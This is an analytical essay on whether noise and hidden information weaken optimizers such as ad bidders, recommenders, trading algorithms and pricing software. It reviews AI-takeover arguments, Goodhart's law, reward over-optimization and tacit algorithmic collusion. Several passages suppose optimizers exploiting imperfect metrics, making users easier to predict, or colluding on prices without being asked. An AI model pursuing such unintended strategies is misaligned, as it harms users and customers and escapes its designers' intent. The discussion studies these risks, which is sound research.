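# What Ad Auctions, Recommenders, Trading Algorithms and Pricing Software Show About Optimization in Messy Environments

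## The argument that messy settings weaken optimizers, and the systems that test it

Companies use advertising auctions, recommender systems, trading algorithms and pricing software to automate very large numbers of small decisions, such as how much to bid for an advertising slot, which video to show next, when to buy a share and what to charge for a litre of fuel. Each system is an optimizer, which means it chooses actions to raise a measured quantity, or metric, such as clicks, watch time, profit or return. Some learn from data which actions work, some follow fixed rules, and most do a bit of both.

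These systems are relevant to the debate over AI risk because of the conditions they work in. Chess programs overtook the best human players around 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, and Go programs followed in the 2010s. Both games have a fully visible board, fixed rules and an undisputed winner. A company that sells advertising has none of these. Its results contain noise, meaning random variation that the system cannot control or predict, as when a shopper abandons a purchase because the doorbell rang. It also works under partial observability, meaning it has data on only some of the factors that determine the results of its actions. Its metric is usually a proxy, a number used in place of what people want, such as clicks in place of interest, and the two can diverge. The effects of a decision may arrive in a second or in five years, so the system's horizon, meaning how far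 ahead it considers consequences when it acts, also matters.

The messiness argument is that noise, hidden information, long time horizons and unclear goals make goal-directed optimization less effective outside games. If that is right, superhuman chess play is poor evidence of what AI could do in business or politics.

### Barak and Edelman on horizons and chaos

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman gave one of the most detailed statements of the argument in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). They argue against the scenario in which AI systems with long-term goals of their own overpower humanity. They expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking, marketing and parts of science, but argue that humans will have those short-term tools too. They therefore compare AI that plans for the long term with people equipped with AI that does not,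 and argue that a takeover would require long-term planning to confer a large advantage.

Barak and Edelman doubt that it does, first because processing more information helps less as the forecast horizon grows. In weather, their main example, a sophisticated model beats a simple rule by a wide margin over a few days, but further out every forecast drifts back towards the seasonal average and the margin disappears. They sketch a curve on which error rises with the horizon until it levels off at the error of a crude heuristic, after which more data, skill or computing power does not help. They think macroeconomic forecasting follows the same pattern. They call the sketch a cartoon, and it does not show where the curve flattens for elections, wars or companies.

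Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish army entrance tests, in which men who became doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees about 0.85, and mayors about 0.6, although those executives earned three times as much as the doctors. They reason that if raw information processing were the key to long-horizon leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers. The data are weak support for this argument because medical schools select on exam results while voters and company boards mostly do not, so the scores partly reflect how each occupation picks its members. The data also cover only the range of scores among Swedish men, which is a narrow base for predictions about machines far outside that range.

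The next step in the argument concerns chaos, in the loose sense that small differences at the start grow into large ones later. A chess program can sacrifice its queen because it has an answer to every reply, and the only justification for the move may be an enormous tree of replies and counter-replies. Barak and Edelman imagine an AI chief executive that runs a company this way. Its strategy would depend on how rivals, regulators and customers each respond, and so many parties are hard to predict that events would soon depart from the tree. They conclude that an AI engineer would be worth far more than an AI chief executive. But this unpredictability mainly weakens plans fixed in advance, and a planner that revises after every surprise, as human executives do, loses less. A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay also objected that an AI needs only one elaborate strategy that works, and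 that general reasons why such strategies tend to fail do not rule out an exception.

Their last relevant argument is about training. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a reward and shifts towards whatever earned more of it. Suppose the reward comes only after $H$ steps, and each step carries a probability $p$ of running into a dead end. The chance that an attempt reaches any reward at all is then

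$$(1-p)^H.$$

With $p$ at 5%, about 60% of ten-step attempts succeed. At a hundred steps about one in 170 does, and at two hundred about one in 28,500. Barak and Edelman argue that AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, avoided the problem because a game allows few legal moves and a program can return to any position and try again. The formula assumes that no useful feedback arrives before the end. When feedback comes at every step, $H$ is effectively one and the difficulty disappears. Since 2022, developers have also applied reinforcement learning well beyond games, including to programming and mathematics, so the obstacle is less general than it looked when Barak and Edelman wrote.

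Barak and Edelman class choosing a stock portfolio to maximize next week's return as a short-term goal, like winning a chess game, and they count systems that execute trades as short-term AI. Financial markets are about as noisy as human affairs get, so on their view noise alone does not make a task too hard for AI. In a footnote, they concede that a system trained on a short-term measure may over-optimize it, in line with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once it is optimized. They expect regularization, which penalizes extreme or overcomplicated solutions during training, to deal with this, but the problem is too important to settle in a footnote. They end the essay by asking for research on how noise and unpredictability affect reinforcement learning, particularly whether bigger models keep their advantage over smaller ones as conditions get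 noisier.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on tasks unlike chess

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reached a similar position from the history of technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, they contrast AlphaZero with self-driving cars. Both improve through a loop in which better software produces better experience, which further improves the software. AlphaZero went through this loop in hours. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because engineers could not safely expand the driving until the previous round had gone well. On this account, messiness slows learning because mistakes can do harm, but the amount of harm varies enormously between settings. A badly chosen advertisement costs a fraction of a cent, so an ad system faces little of the delay that held back self-driving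 cars.

*AI as Normal Technology* also argues that there are few real-world cognitive tasks in which human limitations are so telling that AI can leave people far behind, as it has in chess. In many other tasks, it argues, most of the remaining error is "irreducible" because it comes from randomness in the events themselves, and people are already close to that floor. The paper predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at two such tasks, forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interests. Narayanan's slides of the same title summarize the thesis as "most tasks aren't like chess". They attribute the limits on human ability to computation in chess, to the task itself in writing, and to missing knowledge in medical research, so faster calculation helps much only in chess.

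Scott Alexander replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written on behalf of the AI Futures Project, the group that published the AI 2027 scenario. Alexander accepts that some forecasting error is irreducible but sees no reason to think that humans have already reached the minimum. Forecasting has improved repeatedly within living memory. Philip Tetlock's research identified amateurs who beat earlier forecasters, and the platform Metaculus later found better ways to combine many people's judgements. Alexander says that someone applying Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning in 1980 would have concluded that no one could forecast better than professional pundits. He grants that forecasting is a well-chosen example and that there may be little room to improve on today's best forecasts.

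Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the floor on forecasting error was never a fixed number. Better polling and better training both lower it. They deny that forecasting rewards heavy computation as chess does, because they think a skilled team with simple tools can extract nearly all the information in the available data. This reply makes their claim more plausible but also harder to test. If people's tools improve along with AI, the comparison is always between AI and people who have AI, so human performance at any given date no longer shows where the floor is.

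So both sides agree that noise limits performance, but disagree about how far current systems are from that limit. General arguments have not settled the question. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reports a search that found no principled reason why AI would stop improving once it matched the most capable humans, but describes this as somewhat anecdotal evidence.

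*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Katja Grace, 2022) distinguishes tasks that have a ceiling on performance from contests between rivals. Chaotic systems leave little room to improve on human performance, and Grace doubts that AI will forecast weather much further ahead than people can. In a contest, however, a small advantage is valuable no matter how good the competitors already are. That advantage may not last. Grace imagines much better advertisements soon meeting much better resistance from the people who see them, and rounds of corporate attack and defence ending in a new balance. An optimizer in such a contest can beat every human opponent without increasing the total amount to be won. Advertising, trading and retail pricing are all contests of this sort, so how well an optimizer does depends on whether it is compared with a rival or with the world before anyone had the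 software.

### Three claims inside one argument

The messiness argument runs together at least three claims, and evidence for one can leave the others untouched.

One claim is that messiness lowers performance on the system's own metric. In its weak form this is almost a truism, since a bidder who knew tomorrow's clicks would do better than one who had to guess. The version worth testing is that in messy settings a strong optimizer gains little over a simple rule or a competent person. Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis about irreducible error is a claim of this kind. Testing it requires running the sophisticated system and the simple one under the same noise.

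Another claim is that messiness prevents unintended strategies, meaning ways of raising the metric that the people who built or deployed the system did not design or want. Neither pair of authors quite asserts this, and Barak and Edelman's footnote on over-optimization suggests the opposite. But the argument is reassuring only if the claim holds, because a system can do a lot of damage with a crude trick that exploits its metric. One reason to believe the claim is that a learning system keeps a trick only if it works often enough to stand out from chance, and noise can hide the gain. (The "hot mess" study of language models examines a related idea, that failures on hard tasks are more incoherent than purposeful.) There are also reasons to doubt it. Noise averages out over enough trials, and information hidden from the system is also hidden from its designers, who must then settle for looser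 proxies and may not notice when the metric and the goal diverge. Messiness could therefore make unintended strategies rarer or more common, and we can find out which only by observation.

The remaining claim is that messiness removes the advantage of long-range planning. Barak and Edelman argue mainly for this claim, and their case against a takeover depends mostly on it.

Commercial optimizers provide evidence mainly about performance and unintended strategies. An ad bidder plans over a day at most, and many recommenders plan over a single session. By Barak and Edelman's definitions these are short-term systems, which they expect to be powerful, so a very profitable bidder is consistent with their view. A bidder's failure to plan five years ahead wouldn't support their view either, because it wasn't designed to do that. A short-horizon system that reliably found a profitable trick its makers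 had not wanted, despite noise and hidden information, could count against the wider argument that messy settings weaken optimizers. If two sellers' software holds prices high for months, the result resembles a long-term plan, but it could come from thousands of separate choices, each with a horizon of a few days.

### The four systems

In an advertising auction, the decision is how much to bid for the chance to show one advertisement to one person, an opportunity the industry calls an impression. Advertisers now mostly leave this to software. As *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (2024), a survey from Google, describes the process, the advertiser states a goal and some constraints, for example as many sales as possible at an average cost of no more than a set amount each, and an automated agent turns these into a bid for every search query, based on predictions of how the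 advertisement will perform. *Auto-bidding under Return-on-Spend Constraints with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) writes the task as a problem over $T$ auctions, typically one day's worth:

$$\max_{b_1,\dots,b_T}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t\,x_t(b_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(b_t)\le B, \qquad \mathrm{RoS}\cdot\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(b_t)\le\sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t\,x_t(b_t).$$

Here $b_t$ is the bid in auction $t$, $x_t$ records whether the bid wins, $p_t$ is the payment, and $v_t$ is the value of the impression to the advertiser. The first constraint caps spending at the budget $B$. The second requires at least $\mathrm{RoS}$ (return on spend) units of value for each unit of money spent. Most of the messiness comes from $v_t$, which the bidder does not know when it bids and may learn only after a delay, since a person who clicks today might buy days later.

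The usual solution is simple. *DRIVE* (2026), a paper on bidding methods, notes that under mild assumptions the best policy reduces in practice to multiplying each impression's estimated value by a single number, $\lambda$. If a click is worth $2 and $\lambda$ is 0.8, the software bids $1.60. It lowers $\lambda$ when money is running out too fast and raises it when the budget looks likely to go unspent, so most of the sophistication is in predicting value and adjusting $\lambda$ as the market shifts. Bidders also get many trials. If one advertisement draws clicks from 1.0% of viewers and another from 1.1%, each must be shown roughly 80,000 times before the gap reaches twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from luck. A large advertiser can get there in hours. But the bidder never wins for good, because the budget renews the next morning and rivals have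 adjusted their own bids overnight.

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or products to show a user, and in what order. Typically one stage narrows an enormous catalogue to some hundreds of candidates and another ranks them by a score, usually a weighted sum of the user's predicted reactions or expected viewing time. The system has records of what this person and millions of similar people clicked, watched, skipped and shared, but only company surveys record whether they were glad afterwards. The largest platforms collect billions of reactions a day. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that social media recommenders still depend on business logic that people write by hand, which together with the interface and other components can run to around a million lines of code. Sessions have no win condition, and the user returns with slightly different tastes, which the recommender may have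 helped to change.

Trading algorithms decide what to buy or sell, how much, at what price and when. Some split a large order, such as a pension fund's, so that it moves the price less. Others quote buying and selling prices all day and profit from the difference, and others pick shares to hold for weeks. They receive prices, the visible queue of orders and often news, but not other traders' intentions or hidden orders. They are scored on profit after costs or, when they execute someone else's order, on the price they got against a benchmark. The number of trials varies more than in advertising. A program that quotes prices can send many thousands of orders in a morning, while one that rebalances a portfolio weekly gets 52 rounds a year. Because shares tend to rise and fall together, holding hundreds of them adds less evidence than it seems to. A successful strategy also tends to become less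 profitable, because buying whatever is underpriced raises its price and other firms look for the same pattern.

Pricing software sets or recommends the price of a hotel room, a flat, a tank of fuel or an item on an online marketplace. It works from the seller's own costs, stock and past sales, and usually from competitors' posted prices. It lacks the most useful figure, what each customer would have paid, and it rarely has rivals' costs. The score is revenue, margin or profit. An online seller can change a price many times a day and observe the effect on sales. A landlord lets a given flat perhaps once a year, so software for landlords has to use data from other flats and sometimes from other landlords. Pricing, too, has no final win, because a price that earned well in March may lose customers in April after the shop across the road cuts its own.

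### Algorithm, firm and market

Optimization happens at three levels in these industries. The algorithm adjusts its actions to raise its metric, as the bidder does with $\lambda$ through the day. The firm's engineers choose that metric, compare versions in experiments on live users, and keep whichever version improves the figures that managers care about. The market then selects among firms. A trading firm that loses money for long enough closes, and its competitors' methods handle a larger share of the trading, without anyone having judged those methods best.

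Each level has its own metric and time horizon. A recommender may optimize only for the current session while the company tunes it using experiments that measure how many users remain months later. The system then serves a long-term aim even though the software does no long-range planning. Similarly, a firm can decide to sell at a loss for two years to win market share, yet give its pricing program a target that covers only the next week. Ownership adds a further complication. The Google survey notes that the advertising platform may itself provide the bidding agent, so that one company runs both the auction and the software that spends the advertiser's money in it.

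The levels matter most for unintended strategies, because a tactic that surprises the programmers may be what the sales department wanted. If fuel prices in a town rise after two stations install the same pricing program, the software may have learned that undercutting reduces profit. The vendor may also have tuned it to raise margins and advertised that it did so, or a cheaper third station may have closed. The price record would look much the same in all three cases, so telling them apart takes simulations of the software, comparisons with other towns, or the vendor's documents.

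## What mathematical models predict about noise and imperfect goals

Two things make these markets messy. One is random error in the measured score. A headline may get extra clicks one day because a storm kept people indoors, then return to its usual number on the next trial. The other is a lasting gap between the metric and what people want. A headline that promises more than its article contains gets extra clicks on every trial. The two affect an optimizer differently, as a little algebra shows, although the messiness argument tends to treat them together.

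### Picking the best of 1,000

Suppose a system must choose one of 1,000 advertisements whose true values, $V$, follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the system had the true values, it would pick the best advertisement, which is worth about 3.24 on average. But it has only a score for each advertisement, $M = V + e$, where $e$ is normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, independent of $V$, so it picks the one with the highest score.

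A high score is partly merit and partly luck. To separate them, take $kM$ as an estimate of $V$ and look for the best $k$. The estimate misses by $(1-k)V - ke$, so its average squared error is $(1-k)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(V) + k^2\sigma^2$, which is smallest at

$$k = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\sigma^2}.$$

This is the shrinkage formula. With normal variables, $kM$ is exactly the expected true value of an option that scored $M$. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) derive the same factor for very high scores as a special case of a more general result.

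Scores are more spread out than true values. Their standard deviation is $\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$, so the highest of 1,000 averages $3.24\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$. Multiplying by $k = 1/(1+\sigma^2)$ gives the expected true value of the choice:

$$\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{chosen}}] \approx \frac{3.24}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}.$$

The factor $1/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$ is also the correlation between score and true value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) starts from this relation. With noise of standard deviation 1, the choice is worth about 2.29. With standard deviation 3, it is worth about 1.025 but its score averages 10.25, so a manager who believed the score would expect about ten times the true value.

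The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called this disappointment the optimizer's curse. *Optimizer's curse*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces their simplest illustration, in which three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-looking option appears to be worth 0.85. Smith and Winkler confirmed in a 2007 correction to their paper that the disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart.

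Shrinkage corrects the forecast, but it changes the choice only when some options have had more trials than others. With noise of standard deviation 3, a score of 4 from a single trial shrinks to 0.4, while an average of 2 over 900 trials shrinks only to 1.98, so the second option should be chosen. Companies face the same problem in A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on randomly chosen users. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shrinkage method for these tests.

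The example supports the claim that messiness lowers performance, but in a weaker form than the messiness argument relies on. Without noise, a lazy search that looks at only 10 advertisements gets 1.54, and the thorough search gets 1.70 more. With noise of standard deviation 3, the thorough search gets 1.025 and the lazy one gets 0.49, a difference of only 0.54. The absolute advantage has shrunk by two-thirds, but the thorough search still gets about twice as much as the lazy one. Noise of this kind scales down the results of strong and weak optimizers alike, and the strong ones still do better.

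More data also undo most of the damage. Averaging $n$ trials per option cuts the standard deviation of the noise to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so 900 trials reduce it from 3 to 0.1 and bring the expected value back to about 3.225. Searching more widely is a poor substitute. A budget of a million trials yields about 1.54 if the system tries a million options once each, and about 3.23 if it tries 1,000 options a thousand times each. (A compromise of 10,000 options with a hundred trials each does better still, at about 3.69.)

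All this depends on the errors being independent from one trial to the next. If a storm inflates clicks throughout a Tuesday, 900 trials that day mostly repeat one error. It also depends on having enough trials. A fund that trades once a week would need more than 17 years to collect 900, and the market would change in that time. The messiness argument therefore holds up well for slow decisions with few repetitions.

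### Why averaging leaves a lasting gap

Now add to each option a fixed gap $D$, the part of its score that comes from something nobody wanted, such as a misleading headline. The average of $n$ trials is

$$\bar M_n = V + D + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i.$$

The last term shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, but $D$ does not, because every trial contains the same $D$. If $D$ is normally distributed, independent of $V$, and has standard deviation $d$, the expected true value of the choice becomes $3.24/\sqrt{1+d^2+\sigma^2/n}$. With $d=1$, this cannot exceed 2.29, however many trials are run. Raising that limit takes a different kind of measurement, such as asking readers a week later whether they were glad they clicked.

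According to the same formula, noise holds back unintended strategies, but it holds back useful work in the same proportion. With $d=1$, the system selects for the gap as strongly as for the true value. After one trial with noise of standard deviation 3, the chosen headline has an expected true value of 0.98 and an expected gap of 0.98. After 900 trials, both are 2.29. More data increases both, so a company that pays engineers to remove noise cannot also rely on noise to prevent unintended strategies.

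In this version the gap wastes effort without doing harm, since the true value of the choice still rises. Harm requires the gap to come at the expense of value. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption of independence and find that, for normal variables, each extra point of a very high score brings

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Cov}(V,D)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(D)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(V,D)}$$

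points of true value. They assume that true values vary more than the gap does, which guarantees a positive result. Without that assumption the sign can flip. If $\mathrm{Var}(V)=1$, $\mathrm{Var}(D)=4$ and the covariance is $-1.5$, because the headlines that attract most clicks tend to sit above the worst articles, the fraction is $-0.25$. The best-scoring of 1,000 headlines is then worth about $-1.15$, and a headline drawn at random would have been better.

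### Goodhart's law and rare, very large errors

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it to control something. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this happens. They call the example above regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. They write that no inexact metric can avoid it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest variant to beat and advises readers to "just use Bayes", meaning shrinkage. Both are right, because shrinkage removes the disappointment but doesn't recover the lost value. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the original law wasn't really about the regressional case. That seems fair, since the relationship between score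 and value in the example was imperfect from the start and doesn't collapse.

The other variants can break the relationship between metric and goal. In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes a system into conditions where the old relationship no longer holds, as when a trading rule that made money on orders of a few hundred shares loses it on orders of a million. In causal Goodhart, the optimizer's own intervention breaks the relationship. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is someone who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills and builds so many that they alter the wind. This can happen without any noise or any error in the original model. In adversarial Goodhart, other parties exploit the metric, as publishers do when they write headlines to suit a recommender's ranking formula. In all these cases, past data come from before the change, so collecting more gives little warning. The taxonomy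 shows that messy settings offer many openings for unintended strategies, but it contains no estimate of how often optimizers find them.

The value of the chosen advertisement depends heavily on how often very large errors occur. Suppose there is no noise in the example of 1,000 advertisements, and 999 of them have no gap, but a tracking fault adds 10 points to the score of one at random. The faulty advertisement wins almost every time, and its expected true value is zero, the same as that of an advertisement picked at random. Yet at this fault rate, the correlation between score and true value is 0.95. A normally distributed gap with the same variance would give the same correlation, but the chosen advertisement would have an expected true value of about 3.09. So the correlation, which an analyst would usually check, does not distinguish an excellent metric from a useless one.

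Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve, as with the sizes of cities or stock market moves. When a score is the sum of a true value and an independent heavy-tailed error, a very high score most likely comes from an enormous error rather than from a good option with a moderate error. As the required score rises without limit, the expected true value of the options that pass falls back to the average of all options. If the error's tail is thin enough and true value has no upper limit, expected true value instead grows without limit. Besides independence, the bad result requires the true values to have a sufficiently thinner tail than the errors, so the theorem does not apply when excellent options are as common as enormous errors.

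El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the damage can begin well before the limit. They assume true values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors that follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution. As selection gets stricter, the expected true value rises, then drops sharply towards the average. By their rule of thumb for such errors, safely picking the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995 between the metric and the goal, which no engagement metric is likely to have.

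There is little evidence on whether real metrics have errors like these. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training, and found score distributions that looked mostly thin-tailed. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers cannot locate the breaking point beforehand, because finding it would require the goal they have failed to write down. They conclude that harmful over-optimization is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Their premise is better supported than their conclusion, because a company that cannot calculate the breaking point can still survey a sample of users after each change and stop when satisfaction starts to fall, provided the survey covers whatever is deteriorating.

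The heavy-tailed results undermine the idea that messiness prevents unintended strategies. They also show why "performance" needs a definition, since the system that chose the faulty advertisement did extremely well on its own metric.

### Objectives that leave things out

In the models so far, the optimizer chooses from a fixed set of options. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers an optimizer that keeps changing the world in pursuit of an objective that omits some of what people care about. A state of the world has $L$ attributes, and people want more of each, but the objective includes only $J$ of them, with $J<L$. All $L$ attributes share a resource constraint, so once resources run out, more of one attribute means less of another.

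Their example is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, because diversity and well-being are hard to measure. Suppose the recommender starts with 1 for each rewarded attribute and 7 for each omitted one, a total of 16. As it shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total first rises, reaching 20 when all four attributes equal 5, so a company that judged the system by its early months would be pleased with it. After that, the metric keeps rising but the total falls, ending at about 14.1 with diversity and well-being at zero.

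Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, optimizing any fixed, incomplete objective eventually pushes utility below any given level, however low. For each such level, the states that are both feasible and at least that good must form a compact set, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns combined with rising costs are usually enough to meet this condition. At least one attribute omitted from the objective must also be able to fall far enough, and the optimizer must continue until its objective approaches the highest feasible value.

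The theorem's result depends mostly on the last two conditions, which commercial systems meet only in part. In the recommender example, the damage is moderate because the omitted attributes cannot fall below zero. Real users can also leave a service that makes them miserable enough, which reduces watch time. Well-being therefore affects the metric, though perhaps too late for a system scored on a single session. The theorem is evidence against the claim that messiness prevents unintended strategies only to the extent that messy settings let optimization run this far. The model has no noise, and an optimizer that noise stopped halfway might end up close to the best point. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the paper among works on limiting optimization power for safety.

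Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. If the optimizer can hold every omitted attribute constant, gains on a suitably chosen objective are real gains. Alternatively, people can keep revising the objective to cover whatever currently matters most, which produces steady improvement if the optimizer wastes no resources and does not change the world faster than people can respond. An engineering team that reviews its recommender's metric every quarter is attempting something similar. If the model applies, the team's success depends on how much change the recommender can cause in three months.

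### Predictions that change what they predict

These systems also change the data they learn from. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. Suppose a video would get 10,000 views a week without promotion, and the platform promotes videos in proportion to their predicted views, which adds 500 views for every 1,000 predicted. A model trained on old data predicts 10,000, and the video gets 15,000. Retrained on that figure, the model predicts 15,000, and the video gets 17,500. With further retraining, the prediction and the outcome both approach 20,000.

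Perdomo and colleagues call such a resting point performatively stable. Write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data that appear when a model with parameters $\theta$ is in use, and $\ell$ for its error. In a simplified form of the definitions in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), a stable model satisfies

$$\theta_{S} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{S})}\,\ell(z;\theta),$$

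while a performatively optimal one satisfies

$$\theta_{O} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

The stable model is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. The optimal model has the lowest error once the effect of each possible model on the data is taken into account. A model can therefore score well on the second measure by making people easier to predict, a possible unintended strategy that becomes available only because the system influences its surroundings. (Whether live recommenders shift users' tastes is a matter for experiments.)

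Repeated retraining does not always lead to stable predictions. In the video example, predicted views brought in half as many real ones, so each correction was half the size of the last. If every 1,000 predicted views brought in 1,200 real ones, the predictions would keep rising. If a rise in forecast profit attracted enough rival traders to cut actual profit by more than that rise, successive forecasts would swing ever more widely. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that the framework relies on assumptions about how smoothly data respond to a model, not on a description of what the people involved want. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) removes some of the more restrictive conditions. It proves that algorithms reach stability if they keep their regret low, where regret is the extra loss compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight.

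These results show that simple retraining can adjust to people's reactions without any planning, as long as the reactions are regular enough. This is a problem for the messiness argument, in which such reactions are one of the things that defeat an optimizer. In the example, each round of retraining fits only the latest week's data, yet after a few rounds the platform has doubled the video's audience. Someone who saw only the outcome might think the software had planned the increase. But a model that predicts well at a stable point may still be bad for the people it affects, since stability concerns only the accuracy of its predictions.

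El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated the effect of ignoring this kind of feedback. In their model, a simple recommender adjusts what it shows according to a user's answers, while the user's preferences drift towards what they have already consumed. The test used to choose among 100,000 versions of the algorithm badly underestimated this drift. Satisfaction in the test and satisfaction in use had a correlation of 0.8, but the version that won the test scored 986 in use, when the best available would have scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard such a simple model as compelling evidence about real platforms, but it does show that test results can track performance in use fairly well across all the candidates even when the winner is a very bad one.

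### Collusion when rivals' actions are hidden

The best theoretical argument that messiness can be protective comes from the economics of cartels. Firms that restrict output together can raise the price, but each is tempted to sell a little extra. If everyone's sales are visible, the threat of retaliation can deter them from doing so. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, examined what happens when firms cannot see each other's sales.

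In Green and Porter's model, $n$ firms sell an identical product and each chooses how much to produce. The market price is a function of total output, multiplied by a random demand shock that no firm observes. When the price drops, a firm cannot tell whether a rival has cheated or demand has fallen. The firms therefore use a price-trigger strategy, in which they restrict output as long as the price stays above an agreed trigger price $\bar p$. When the price falls below $\bar p$, they all return to ordinary competitive output for $T-1$ periods, then start cooperating again.

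The value to firm $i$ of producing $r$ in cooperative periods is

$$V_i(r) = \frac{\delta_i}{1-\beta} + \frac{\gamma_i(r)-\delta_i}{1-\beta+(\beta-\beta^{T})\,F(r)}.$$

Here $\gamma_i(r)$ is the expected profit in a cooperative period, $\delta_i$ is the profit during a price war, $\beta$ is the weight on next period's profit relative to this period's, and $F(r)$ is the probability that the price falls below the trigger. Producing more raises $\gamma_i(r)$, but it lowers the price, which raises $F(r)$. Cooperation holds when, for every firm, the gain from selling one more unit equals the expected loss from the higher risk of a price war.

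Price wars therefore break out even though nobody cheats. All the firms know that a low price was bad luck, since each can work out that cheating wouldn't have paid its rivals. They have to start a price war anyway, because cheating would pay if they let low prices pass. In one of Green and Porter's examples, the price has a 2.5% chance each week of setting off a ten-week war, which means about one war a year. The cartel then spends a fifth of its time at war, and if the firms are patient it loses about a fifth of the extra profit from colluding. These numbers are close to Porter's estimates for an American railway cartel of the 1880s. To keep the wars short and rare, firms may also have to give up some profit by restricting output less than a monopolist would.

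This supports the claim that messiness lowers performance. It also gives some support to the claim that messiness prevents unintended strategies, if the firms' software colludes without anyone having asked it to. But firms can still collude despite the noise, though less profitably. In Green and Porter's model, repeated price wars are part of how collusion survives, although economists had often taken them as a sign that attempts at collusion were failing.

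The strategy does need firms that care about the future, since with $\beta=0$ no threat of a later price war would matter. But they need to look only weeks or months ahead, not over the long campaigns that Barak and Edelman have in mind. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, showed that firms in the Green–Porter model can do as well as any symmetric arrangement allows with just two levels of output and a rule for switching between them. A very simple program could follow such a rule, but finding it is harder. Green and Porter thought it natural to assume an explicit agreement, given how closely the firms must coordinate, although they allowed that a tacit one was logically possible. Simulations can test whether learning algorithms can arrive at price-trigger strategies unaided.

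The result depends on rivals' output being hidden and on the market price being an unreliable guide to it. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) study the reverse case, in which firms know how much their rivals sold but not at what price, as can happen when sellers negotiate discounts in private. Many online shops and fuel stations, by contrast, publish prices that a competitor's software can read within minutes. Demand still varies unpredictably, but a seller who undercuts the others cannot disguise it as a fall in demand.

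## Simulated markets where algorithms see prices clearly

Visible prices make it easier to punish a seller who undercuts, but sellers still need a strategy for doing so. Economists have tested whether pricing software can find one on its own. They put two or more learning programs in a simulated market, instruct each to maximize its own profit, and see whether they settle on a supracompetitive price, meaning one above what independent, competing sellers would charge. If the price stays there without any agreement or communication, the result is tacit collusion. Researchers can also force one seller to cut its price and record how the others respond, which would be difficult in a live market.

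### How Q-learning sets a price

Most of these studies use Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a running estimate of the long-run payoff of each action in each situation. The estimates fill a table. In a pricing game, each row is a situation, or state, usually the prices that all sellers charged in the last period, and each column is a price that the program could charge now. The entry $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total profit from charging price $a$ in state $s$ and pricing as well as possible afterwards, with later profits counting for less. After each period, the program corrects one entry:

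$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[\pi+\delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit just earned, $s'$ is the new state, and $\delta$ is the discount factor, or the weight on next period's profit. The new estimate in the brackets is the latest profit plus the discounted value of the best option in the new state. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves towards that estimate.

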